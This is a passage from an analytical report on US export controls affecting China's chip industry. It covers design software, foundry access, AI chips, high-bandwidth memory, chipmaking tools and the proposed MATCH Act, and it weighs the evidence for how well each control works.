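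China has 82 of the world's 140 EDA companies, but only seven of those 82 employ more than 200 people. The Chinese companies together spend about $270 million a year on research, out of $4.6 billion worldwide. Empyrean spent 365 million yuan (about $50 million), or 73% of its revenue, on research in one reporting period, according to TrendForce. Synopsys spends about $2.4 billion a year on research, roughly a third of its $7 billion in revenue. Experts cited by Reinsch and Junusova think China will need at least another decade to produce leading EDA software.

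### Why the software needs the foundry

Chip designers need the foundry's process design kit as well as good software. For example, SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 both save space by isolating neighbouring cells in a row with a single narrow gap, where older processes used a double one. Ahmad and Wagner explain that this makes a transistor's electrical behaviour depend more on what lies next to it. The foundry has to measure this effect and include it in the kit. Without that data, a timing program would predict the wrong delays, and the chip could fail even after passing every check.

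Foundries also keep changing their kits. In *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, Richardson and Aarne estimate from Chinese industry writers that a new version appears about once a month on average and that a foundry generally supports only the latest one. A designer therefore needs a continuing relationship with both the foundry and the software supplier.

Foundries and EDA companies start developing a process design kit together about 24 months before production, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and the foundry specifies which programs customers must use for the final checks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout to pass Siemens' Calibre. A Chinese supplier with an equally good program could not sell it for those checks until the foundry approved it.

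At SMIC, the same dependence can help Chinese suppliers. SMIC can share its data with Empyrean or Huawei and approve their programs. It could also keep writing kits for old versions of American software, which TSMC would have little reason to do. That would explain how HiSilicon could design for N+3, a process that reached the market in 2025, with programs that had received no updates since 2020. Neither SMIC nor HiSilicon has said whether they did this.

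### What the restrictions show

The United States has restricted design software in several steps:

| Date | Restriction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | American suppliers lose the right to sell Huawei software or updates | Huawei keeps using what it has |
| August 2022 | Software for gate-all-around transistors needs a licence | Suppliers remove that feature and sell the rest |
| December 2024 | Some software for multi-patterning and multi-chip packages needs a licence if it is for advanced chips | Empyrean also joins the Entity List |
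| May–July 2025 | Much broader limits on EDA sales to China | The US government lifts them after about five weeks |

Huawei is the longest-running test of how limits on American software affect chip design. The phone chips its subsidiary HiSilicon has released since 2023 disprove Kleinhans and Baisakova's prediction that these limits would make modern chip design almost impossible for the company.

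It is less clear which software HiSilicon used. Ahmad and Wagner take the chips as proof that Huawei had working domestic tools. But Reinsch and Junusova report that Huawei had bought many ten-year licences for American software that supports designs down to 7 nm. SMIC's N+2 and N+3 are both 7 nm-class processes, so HiSilicon may have used that software for much of the design work. If Huawei signed those contracts before its listing in May 2019, the last will expire by spring 2029. Replacing the software could then be harder than it appears from the chips released so far.

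In September 2026, Huawei described its new phone chip as free of American components, as Amir (2026) reports in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*. Design software is not a component, so this description leaves open whether Huawei used American software to design the chip.

Poor software would also do damage that a teardown cannot reveal. TrendForce reports that eight out of ten chip designers now fail at their first attempt, and Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that another attempt at the most advanced processes costs $50 million to $100 million and takes 6 to 12 months. If HiSilicon's programs catch fewer mistakes than its rivals', it may need more attempts and launch its chips later, though the finished chips could still be good.

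The 2022 restriction is a much weaker test. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Samsung uses this structure at 3 nm and TSMC at 2 nm, but SMIC's best processes still use fins, so a designer working with SMIC has no use for the restricted software. Xiaomi did not need it either, because TSMC's 3 nm processes also use fins. The rule will matter to Xiaomi if it wants to follow its rivals to 2 nm. According to Reinsch and Junusova, customers in China who already had the full software could keep using it, but without updates.

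The 2025 limits on software were the closest thing to a test of software controls alone, because earlier ones had always come with limits on hardware. Richardson and Aarne argue that analysts blamed software controls for damage that hardware controls had done. Huawei, for instance, lost access to TSMC's manufacturing when it lost its software suppliers.

In late May 2025 the US government told the three big suppliers of chip design software to stop much of their business in China. It reversed the decision on 3 July, after trade talks in which China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths. Synopsys and Cadence quickly said they were restoring access, according to the research firm Kharon. The Wire China reports that Chinese developers benefited from the ban.

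The five-week ban was too short to show whether Chinese chips would have got worse. Getting an advanced chip from code to silicon takes 12 to 24 months, so the ban covered 5 to 10% of one project, and engineers could keep using software already on their computers during that time. The episode can only show how customers reacted to the risk of another ban.

Even that evidence is mixed. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year, and its management said companies it could not sell to were turning to local suppliers. But Kundojjala and colleagues also report that Cadence's business in China grew more than the company had forecast that year. Both companies faced the same ban, so Synopsys's decline was probably partly due to its own problems, including a weak year for licensed blocks worldwide.

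### How much better software could add

Software further complicates comparisons between the chips TSMC made for HiSilicon and those SMIC made, because HiSilicon lost updates to its American design software at about the same time as it lost access to TSMC. Some of the apparent effect of SMIC's process could therefore be due to outdated software.

Suppliers' own claims give a rough idea of how large that effect might be. Cadence said in 2015 that its new layout program improved power, performance and area by 10 to 20%. It later added an AI program that adjusts the layout process automatically. Customers had used this program for more than 1,000 chips by early 2025. Kundojjala and colleagues list gains from it of 8 to 11% at Samsung's Indian design centre, and cuts of 5% in area and at least 6% in power for a MediaTek chip.

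Arm's C1 Ultra core is twice as fast as the main core of the Kirin 9030 Pro. If HiSilicon could turn a full 20% gain into speed, that would account for

ln 1.2 / ln 2 ≈ 0.26,

or about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale. A 10% gain would account for 14%. Companies advertise their best results, so these figures are probably generous. On the other hand, they compare a good program with a better one, and a designer with no adequate program for some step would lose much more. Huawei's finished chips suggest that it is not in that position at 7 nm.

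Older software also means a team needs more engineers. SemiAnalysis estimates that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by only 20%. If all the productivity growth came from new software, a team whose programs stayed the same for five years would need about two and a half times as many engineers as its rivals for the same work (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Huawei can pay for extra engineers, but a start-up in the same position might never finish its chip.

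### Arm's cores and Huawei's own

American and British companies had more than 90% of the market for licensed blocks in 2019. Arm is the most important supplier, and Shivakumar reports that its cores ran 90% of the world's mobile phone applications in 2020. VeriSilicon, the leading Chinese supplier, ranked seventh in 2022 with 3% of the market.

Chinese designers can still license very good phone cores, as Xiaomi did for the XRING O3. Huawei's access is less clear. Its Kirin 9000S had small Arm cores from 2021, so the 2019 listing did not end its use of new Arm designs. HiSilicon has since switched entirely to its own TaiShan cores, perhaps because it could not license Arm's best cores or because it did not want to depend on a supplier it could lose.

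TaiShan cores still follow Arm's instruction set, the list of commands that software can give a processor, so they can run programs written for Arm phones. Switching to RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use without a licence, would remove this last dependence on Arm. Reinsch and Junusova report that HiSilicon has been working on RISC-V designs to replace Arm's. Somebody still has to design a fast RISC-V core, and software makers have to adapt their programs to it.

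HiSilicon's own cores are respectable. Ahmad and Wagner place the 9030 Pro's middle cores at about the level of Arm's A720 in performance per clock cycle, and its small cores near the A520. Both Arm designs date from 2023, so HiSilicon's middle and small cores were about two years behind when the chip came out in late 2025. The main core was about four years behind.

A licence from Arm could help most with the main core. The C1 Ultra does 45% more work per clock cycle, which is much more than the likely gain from better software. Huawei would not get all of that improvement, because N+3 is poorly suited to such a wide core. Still, the lack of a licence probably accounts for part of the deficit in tests of Huawei's SMIC-made chips, whether Huawei was refused one or never asked.

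### Does design skill fade without a leading foundry?

Design teams learn by working on real chips. Engineers who lose access to the newest manufacturing processes stop practising with the design rules for those processes, and no longer get early design kits or advice from the foundry's staff. If this slowly erodes their skill, the lag in manufacturing will eventually cause a lag in design too.

The most specific sign of such a decline is that the Kirin 9030 Pro lacks fast standard cells, which Ahmad and Wagner linked to SMIC's few customers and limited design software. Standard cells involve both design and manufacturing, and a foundry with few customers has less reason to pay for a second, faster set.

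The finding rests on a few cuts through the CPU cores. Ahmad and Wagner also looked for other cells in the graphics processor, but their cut hit the memory beside it, so a second library could exist elsewhere on the chip. They also found only compact cells in the core they examined in MediaTek's Helio G99, although TSMC certainly offered fast ones. MediaTek was saving money on a chip for phones that cost about $100. Huawei had no such reason to leave fast cells out of a flagship's main core, so their absence there is more telling.

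Xiaomi's engineers designed their own cells for TSMC's process, which also suggests that the single library in Huawei's chip reflects a shortage of support around the designers more than a shortage of skill.

HiSilicon's layouts have in fact improved. Going by the gate spacing and cell height of N+2 and N+3, a circuit with the same cells should have shrunk to

(57 / 63) × (228 / 252) ≈ 0.82

of its former area, a reduction of 18%. The middle cores shrank by about 22% and each unit of the graphics processor by about 28%, even though HiSilicon added hardware for ray tracing, a way of calculating realistic light. After allowing for the smaller cells, the middle core is about 5% smaller than expected and the graphics unit 12%. More flexible wiring in the new process may have contributed, but a team that was losing its skill in physical design would be unlikely to get results like these.

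Folding a circuit also poses problems that few designers anywhere have had to solve. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype program for planning and laying out LogicFolding chips. Huawei's old American licences are unlikely to cover this work, and since December 2024 the US has also controlled exports of some software for multi-chip packages. The prototype shows that Chinese researchers are working on new design methods as well as copying old ones, though it is far from replacing everything Synopsys or Cadence sells.

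The wider labour market shows no sign that design is shrinking. China had 3,243 chip-design companies in 2022, 433 more than a year earlier. The average salary of a chip-design engineer has doubled since 2018, from about 200,000 to 400,000 yuan, according to Reinsch and Junusova. Rising pay can result from a shortage of good engineers as much as from a thriving industry, and experts they cite say most graduates lack practical experience.

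Paper counts at ISSCC, the main conference on circuit design, need similar care. Papers usually have to include measurements from a working chip, so a growing number of accepted papers from one country is good evidence that more of its teams can design new circuits that work. But many of these chips are small, and circuits such as radio receivers or power converters do not need the newest manufacturing process. University teams can also have their test chips made abroad. A high count would therefore be evidence against a general decline in Chinese circuit research, but HiSilicon could still be falling behind in large processors.

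HiSilicon has gone six years without a leading foundry, and its layouts, cores and stacking methods all improved in the last three. It lacks experience with processes SMIC does not have, such as those with gate-all-around transistors. That gap will grow as long as SMIC stays behind, and it would slow HiSilicon down if it regained access to TSMC.

### A second choke point?

Some US officials have seen restricting design software as a separate way to hold China back. Blocking China's access to it was one of four broad aims of the October 2022 controls, according to CSIS. The argument for going further is that the market is concentrated in three suppliers, all based in the United States, and China has no complete alternative for advanced chips.

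Reinsch and Junusova argue the opposite, that controls push Chinese companies to replace American software and so weaken the US lead. Their report received funding from Applied Materials, which makes equipment for fabs, and SEMI ESDA, an association of design-software companies, according to CSIS's page for the report. Applied Materials and the association's members lose sales when the government tightens controls. The argument may still be right, and Synopsys's remarks about its lost customers support it, though Synopsys has the same interest.

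The market figures only modestly support the replacement argument. Chinese suppliers nearly doubled their share between 2018 and 2020, around the time Huawei lost its access, but gained just one percentage point by 2022. Controls seem to have increased Chinese companies' demand for alternatives much faster than suppliers could build them. TrendForce expects US limits to speed up the development of Chinese software mainly for older processes, where it is already closest to being good enough. The 2025 ban probably gave the United States the disadvantages of both approaches, since it gave every Chinese customer a reason to look for another supplier but ended before it could delay any chips.

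A lasting ban would hurt designers such as Xiaomi most, because they work at 3 nm and have no Chinese software to fall back on. But they also need TSMC to make their chips, and the United States can already block that. For chips made at SMIC, software that handles 7 nm is enough, and Huawei evidently has it. Software would become a more useful second choke point if SMIC reached 5 nm-class production or began making gate-all-around transistors, because SMIC could then make chips that Chinese software could not yet handle.

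## What each kind of export control constrains

US export controls on China's chip industry restrict design software, finished AI chips, the services of foreign foundries, fast memory, and the machines that fabs use. These controls have very different effects on a country with good designers and weaker fabs. For example, a ban on finished chips removes a competitor of Chinese designers, while a ban on foundry services removes their supplier.

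### Finished AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of the fastest AI chips to China. The first version of the rule covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower links, and in October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test. Since then the main measure has been total processing performance, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores

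312 × 16 = 4,992

and is just over the limit. A second test, of performance per unit of chip area, covers smaller chips that buyers could use in larger numbers.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the United States was still allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 is far above the limit but one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had nonetheless stopped selling the H200 in China, where it earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips in its latest quarter. Congress was considering two bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

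Chip controls limit Chinese AI companies' access to computing power. They don't directly restrict Chinese chip designers, who gain customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The controls immediately stop new orders, but buyers can turn to Chinese chips, weaker foreign chips, smuggled chips, or computers rented in other countries.

The evidence that these controls work is mixed. McGuire calculates from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that the performance of Huawei's best AI chip will fall from 20% of the best American chip's to 4% by the end of 2027. A Chinese data centre would then need 25 Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, up from five. But plans can change, and a gap between the two companies' products is mostly evidence about controls on making chips, since Huawei cannot use TSMC. The sales ban's effect depends on how many foreign chips still get through. Sujai Shivakumar,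 Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell point out in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* that chips are small, easy to hide and made by the million. They describe three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips.

### Foreign foundries

The same performance limit applies to chips that Chinese companies design. Under a version of the foreign direct product rule, a foundry in Taiwan that uses US technology needs a licence to ship chips above the limit to China. TSMC suspended Biren's production in 2022 for this reason. Stricter rules, which also cover slower chips, apply to Huawei and some other companies on the Entity List.

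A foundry can enforce such rules only if it knows what it is making and for whom. Mondaq's *BIS issues export control compliance requirements for semiconductor fabricators* reports that US officials suspected some designers of misrepresenting their chips' performance and purpose. TSMC had filled an order for Sophgo that ended up in Huawei's AI chips, which exposed the same weakness.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip. The rule also applies to companies that package and test chips, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer has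 US approval, or if a trusted foundry or packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The count includes every die in the package, so a designer cannot get below it by splitting an AI chip into pieces. At about 138 million transistors per mm², which is roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm process on Ahmad and Wagner's scale, the limit corresponds to

30,000 million / 138 million ≈ 217 mm²

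of silicon. Phone processors are normally well below that. The Kirin 9000 had 15.3 billion transistors and Xiaomi's XRING O3 has 24 billion. NIO's driving chip, with more than 50 billion, is over the limit even though nobody would use it to train a large AI model.

Enforcement appears to have been loose at first. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to apply the rule. The November 2026 rule then removed some of the ways to clear a chip.

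Foundry controls withhold advanced manufacturing, which a country with good designers and weaker fabs lacks. In the two-way test, they move a Chinese designer from *Q*(C, B) to *Q*(C, C). The designer is affected once the notice period ends and its stock of chips runs out. The only large-scale replacement is a Chinese foundry, and the designer must redesign its chips to use one. Huawei's collapse in the Chinese phone market in late 2020 is the best evidence that any of these controls had an effect, though the August 2020 rule made the collapse worse by also cutting off chips bought from other companies.

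### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and connected by thousands of vertical wires. A stack of the HBM3 generation has 1,024 data lines that each carry 6.4 billion bits a second, which gives

1,024 × 6.4 / 8 ≈ 819 gigabytes a second.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring a licence to export memory stacks to China if they deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per mm². An HBM3 stack covers about 110 mm² and delivers roughly 7.4 gigabytes a second per mm², far over the limit, while ordinary phone memory is far below it. The rule also applies to stacks made abroad with US technology, so it covers the South Korean suppliers Samsung and SK Hynix as well as America's Micron. The rule was still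 in force in December 2026.

Skill in designing processors does little to help China replace imported HBM, because HBM is mainly a manufacturing problem. The obvious Chinese supplier is CXMT, whose ordinary memory is a generation or two old. CXMT was not on the Entity List when McGuire testified in November 2025, and its absence made it harder for US officials to stop equipment from reaching its fabs. CSIS cites an estimate that China's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing to 5% in five years, largely because of CXMT, but most of that memory was not HBM.

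Memory controls start to matter when buyers use up their stocks. If each AI chip needs *d* processor dies and *m* memory stacks, a company with *D* dies and *M* stacks can build at most

min(*D* / *d*, *M* / *m*)

chips. Huawei had so many TSMC-made dies that, for a time, memory could well have been its tighter limit. Little public evidence separates the two shortages, because Huawei does not publish its stocks of either part.

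### Tools, parts and servicing

Equipment accounts for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to McGuire, and five companies sell 80 to 85% of it: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The first controls on this equipment targeted single companies or machines. In 2018 the United States put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2020 it added SMIC to the list.

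The October 2022 rules were much broader. They blocked exports of certain advanced US tools to anywhere in China, and of all US tools to any Chinese fab making advanced chips, which for logic means 16/14 nm or better. They also barred Americans from servicing equipment at those fabs. The Commerce Department later put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which cut them off from American parts.

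The Netherlands and Japan introduced controls of their own, but these left gaps. McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, described the differences in 2025:

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools, anywhere in China | Blocked | Mostly blocked, but some DUV machines allowed |
| Less advanced tools for advanced fabs | Blocked | Mostly allowed |
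| Servicing at advanced fabs | Blocked | Mostly allowed |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Mostly blocked | Mostly allowed |

A December 2024 US rule extended export controls to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any US content or a single chip made with US technology. Nearly every modern tool contains such a chip. But the rule exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which make the most important tools.

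Tool controls target fabrication capability by withholding the equipment needed to build better fabs. A Chinese fab can make up for lost supply with machines it already has, tools that US allies can still legally export, or Chinese tools. Chinese tools are a weak substitute. Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, and McGuire thinks a fab using only their equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90 nm chips, a technology from 2004.

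The number of generations by which China trails the leading foundries does not show that the controls pushed it further behind, though they may have kept SMIC from catching up. McGuire says the gap grew from two generations in 2019 to three, and cites this as evidence that the controls work. But Khan already put China three generations behind in January 2021, before the broad controls of 2022, so the gap has hardly changed since, even though SMIC went from 14 nm to its third 7 nm-class process. The extra patterning steps that SMIC needs are better evidence that the controls have held it back.

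China also bought a great deal of equipment while it could. It bought 15 to 20 immersion DUV machines a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024, about 70% of all that ASML sold that year. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American toolmakers were not allowed to supply.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may close many of these gaps. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes two main problems the bill addresses: listed Chinese companies can buy through subsidiaries and front companies, and allied suppliers can sell and service what American suppliers may not.

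The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 150 days to block covered American tools from all of China. US officials would have the same 150 days to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. If an ally had not done so by then, the department would have to apply US controls to that country's tools. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

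The bill covers all immersion DUV machines. It also covers other tools unless China can meet 75% of demand with products that chipmakers elsewhere would use as willingly as the market leader's. Since Chinese toolmakers supplied so little of their own market in 2023, few types of advanced tool would be excluded. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

Even this bill would give Chinese fabs time to prepare. If it became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline for allies would be late May 2027, or late August with the extension. At its 2024 rate, China could buy another 37 immersion machines by the first deadline (150 days) or 59 by the second (240 days). The drafters evidently expected stockpiling, because officials who want the extension must report what they have done to prevent it.

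Negotiators have already weakened the bill. As introduced, it required officials to deny licences for servicing equipment at the main Chinese fabs, but Faisal reports that companies such as ASML would now need only US permission to do this work. Negotiators also made a concession on cryogenic etching tools, though Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that existing rules already restrict many of these. The bill still includes the limits on immersion DUV machines.

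The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Five days later IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch government was trying to stop it. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the bill would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%.

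A law would also be harder to trade away than the current chip controls, which the Commerce Department has imposed through its own rules since October 2022. An administration can loosen those rules during negotiations, as it did for design software in 2025.

### Months or years?

One argument is that foundry controls take effect within months but work on a company only once, while tool controls take years and limit what China can produce. Much of this is correct, but both parts need a correction.

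Foundry controls take effect within months, as they did in 2020, when Huawei lost access to TSMC. But Huawei later obtained TSMC chips through intermediaries, until TSMC stopped that supply in 2024. The United States can also restore access and withdraw it again.

A government can use the threat of cutting a designer off from TSMC only once. A designer that has already moved to SMIC has little reason to fear losing TSMC, and several Chinese AI-chip companies moved orders to China before anyone cut them off. The damage continues for as long as the control does, because the designer misses each year's improvements at TSMC. The loss, *Q*(C, B) − *Q*(C, C), grows if TSMC advances faster than SMIC.

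Tool controls can be much faster than the argument implies. Fujian Jinhua was still preparing for mass production when it lost American equipment in 2018, and it nearly went out of business. SMIC had working production lines when it joined the list in 2020, and it went on to bring out several 7 nm-class processes. The difference is in how many machines a company already has. The number of wafers that a group of fabs can print each month is at most

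*W* = *M* × *h* / *E*,

where *M* is the number of lithography machines, *h* the exposures each can make in a month and *E* the exposures each wafer needs. A ban on new machines stops *M* from growing but does not reduce it. Multi-patterning raises *E*, so more advanced chips use up the same machines faster.

Suppose that an immersion machine makes 4,000 exposures a day and that a 7 nm-class wafer needs 40 of them. The 90 machines China bought in 2024 could then print

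90 × 4,000 × 30 / 40 = 270,000

wafers a month, nine times the 30,000 that Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could easily reach at 7 nm. Both assumptions are rough, and many of the machines went to memory makers or to fabs making older kinds of chip. Still, the number of DUV machines probably does not limit China's output of 7 nm-class chips at present. Yield and other types of tool are more likely limits. A ban on new DUV sales in 2027 would therefore take years to lower the ceiling.

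A ban on servicing could act sooner, because it would reduce the number of working machines. McGuire argues that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. But US companies stopped servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, and SMIC still brought its N+3 process into production three years later, so Chinese engineers evidently found ways to maintain at least some American machines or do without them. Lithography machines may be harder to maintain, and nobody has yet tested this by withdrawing ASML's support.

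| Control | What it interrupts | Time to first effect | Replacement | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Buying foreign chips | Immediate for legal sales | Chinese chips, smuggling, rented computers | Clear for legal sales, uncertain for total computing power |
| Foreign foundries | Making Chinese designs abroad | Months | Chinese foundries, after a redesign | Strong, mostly from Huawei |
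| Fast memory | Completing AI chips | Months, depending on stocks | Stocks, later CXMT | Thin |
| New tools | Building and improving fabs | Years for a working fab, less for a new one | Machines already bought, allied and Chinese tools | Good for cost and complexity |
| Servicing | Keeping fabs running | Possibly months | Chinese engineers and parts | Untested for lithography |

### One 5 nm layout under each control

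Suppose a Chinese company has finished a chip layout for TSMC's 5 nm process. The layout could be for a 100 mm² phone processor with about 14 billion transistors, or a 400 mm² AI chip with about 55 billion.

Controls on finished chips have no effect on the phone processor. They help the AI chip sell in China, because buyers there cannot get Nvidia's best products.

The phone processor has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so foundry controls allow TSMC to deliver it if an approved company confirms the count. The rule of November 2026 has made this clearance harder to get. The AI chip is over the limit, and TSMC would probably need a licence for it. If TSMC stops producing a chip, the chip's designer must redesign it for SMIC, which is likely to take more than a year.

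The new chip will also be larger. SMIC's N+3 process is less dense than TSMC's 5 nm, so the same circuit needs about 1.22 times the area (138 / 113.4). The table combines this ratio with the yield formula and the 2023 defect rates used earlier for AI dies.

| | Phone processor | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Area at TSMC | 100 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Area at SMIC | 122 mm² | 486 mm² |
| Silicon per working chip at TSMC | 107 mm² | 529 mm² |
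| Silicon per working chip at SMIC | 144 mm² | 960 mm² |
| Extra silicon needed | 34% | 81% |

The real penalty is probably larger, since N+3 is newer and more complicated than the process those defect rates apply to. Both chips would also run more slowly or use more power.

Tool controls don't affect this company while TSMC still makes its chip. If it has to use SMIC, they limit how good the process is and how many wafers are available. The AI chip would be affected more because it uses much more silicon.

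Memory controls do not affect the phone processor. For the AI chip, they could be as damaging as losing the foundry, because even if TSMC delivered perfect dies, the company would have no fast memory to use with them. The designers could adapt the chip to ordinary memory, but it would spend more time waiting for data.

The controls on foundries and tools therefore reinforce each other. A designer with access to both TSMC and SMIC will use whichever gives the better result, so SMIC's weakness does not hold it back. Once the designer loses access to TSMC, every limit on SMIC's tools also limits the designer. If SMIC caught up with TSMC, losing that access would hardly matter.

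### Should the controls be tighter?

McGuire argues for tighter controls on chipmaking tools because withholding AI chips from China works only while China cannot make equally good ones, and it cannot make them without foreign equipment. He wants the United States to block all tools that process 300 mm wafers, the size every advanced fab uses, and to suspend allies' exemptions until their controls match its own. He would also restrict foreign companies' servicing of chipmaking tools.

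Most fabs making chips at 90 nm or below also use 300 mm wafers, so this control would affect ordinary chips for cars and appliances as well as advanced ones. McGuire considers that breadth an advantage because he expects China's share of production at 28 nm and older to rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027. For allied governments it is a major drawback, and they have less reason to accept it than a narrow ban on the most advanced machines.

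The best objection to McGuire's plan is that it would give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers. A new tool improves mainly through use in real fabs, and a Chinese fab that can buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron has little reason to help a local supplier fix its tools. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML would lose sales, but that does not make the argument wrong. McGuire answers that China was trying to replace foreign tools long before the controls, and that the machines are too complicated to copy quickly. ASML's chief executive has put China 10 to 15 years behind the company's most advanced technology.

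Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue more broadly that controls speed up replacement throughout the industry. They call controls "at best a short-term palliative" and want the United States and its allies to spend more on their own chip research and production. They also worry that American toolmakers and chip companies will have less money for research if they lose Chinese customers.

Some of their evidence is less impressive than it looks. They report that Huawei's Pura 70 phones had 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones, but this count leaves out the imported machines SMIC used to make the processor. They also cite a Peking University transistor that was 40% faster than TSMC's 3 nm devices, but making a transistor in a laboratory is much easier than mass-producing chips with billions of them.

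CSIS disagrees with McGuire less than it first appears. It accepts that controls on equipment could work better than controls on chips, because toolmakers produce few machines, and these are heavy and hard to install and maintain. Huawei had a new phone processor about three years after it lost access to TSMC, while China still has no equivalent of ASML's best immersion machines. If controls do push China to develop replacements faster, the effect has been much greater for chips than for the tools that make them.

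SMIC's processes are also spreading to Hua Hong, which weakens sanctions aimed at SMIC alone. Ahmad and Wagner think Chinese AI-chip designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head could benefit. The risk is greater if Hua Hong can still buy equipment that SMIC cannot. McGuire warned in 2025 that Hua Hong's subsidiary HLMC, which he calls Huali, was developing a 7 nm process and was not on the Entity List.

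The MATCH Act largely covers this case. It restricts Hua Hong by name, along with any company that has a technology-transfer agreement with a listed firm, so a later licensee would face the same restrictions. US officials would still have to find out that the agreement existed. A countrywide ban on tools avoids that problem because it applies to every Chinese-owned fab. A licence from SMIC doesn't include lithography machines, so HLMC has to find its own.
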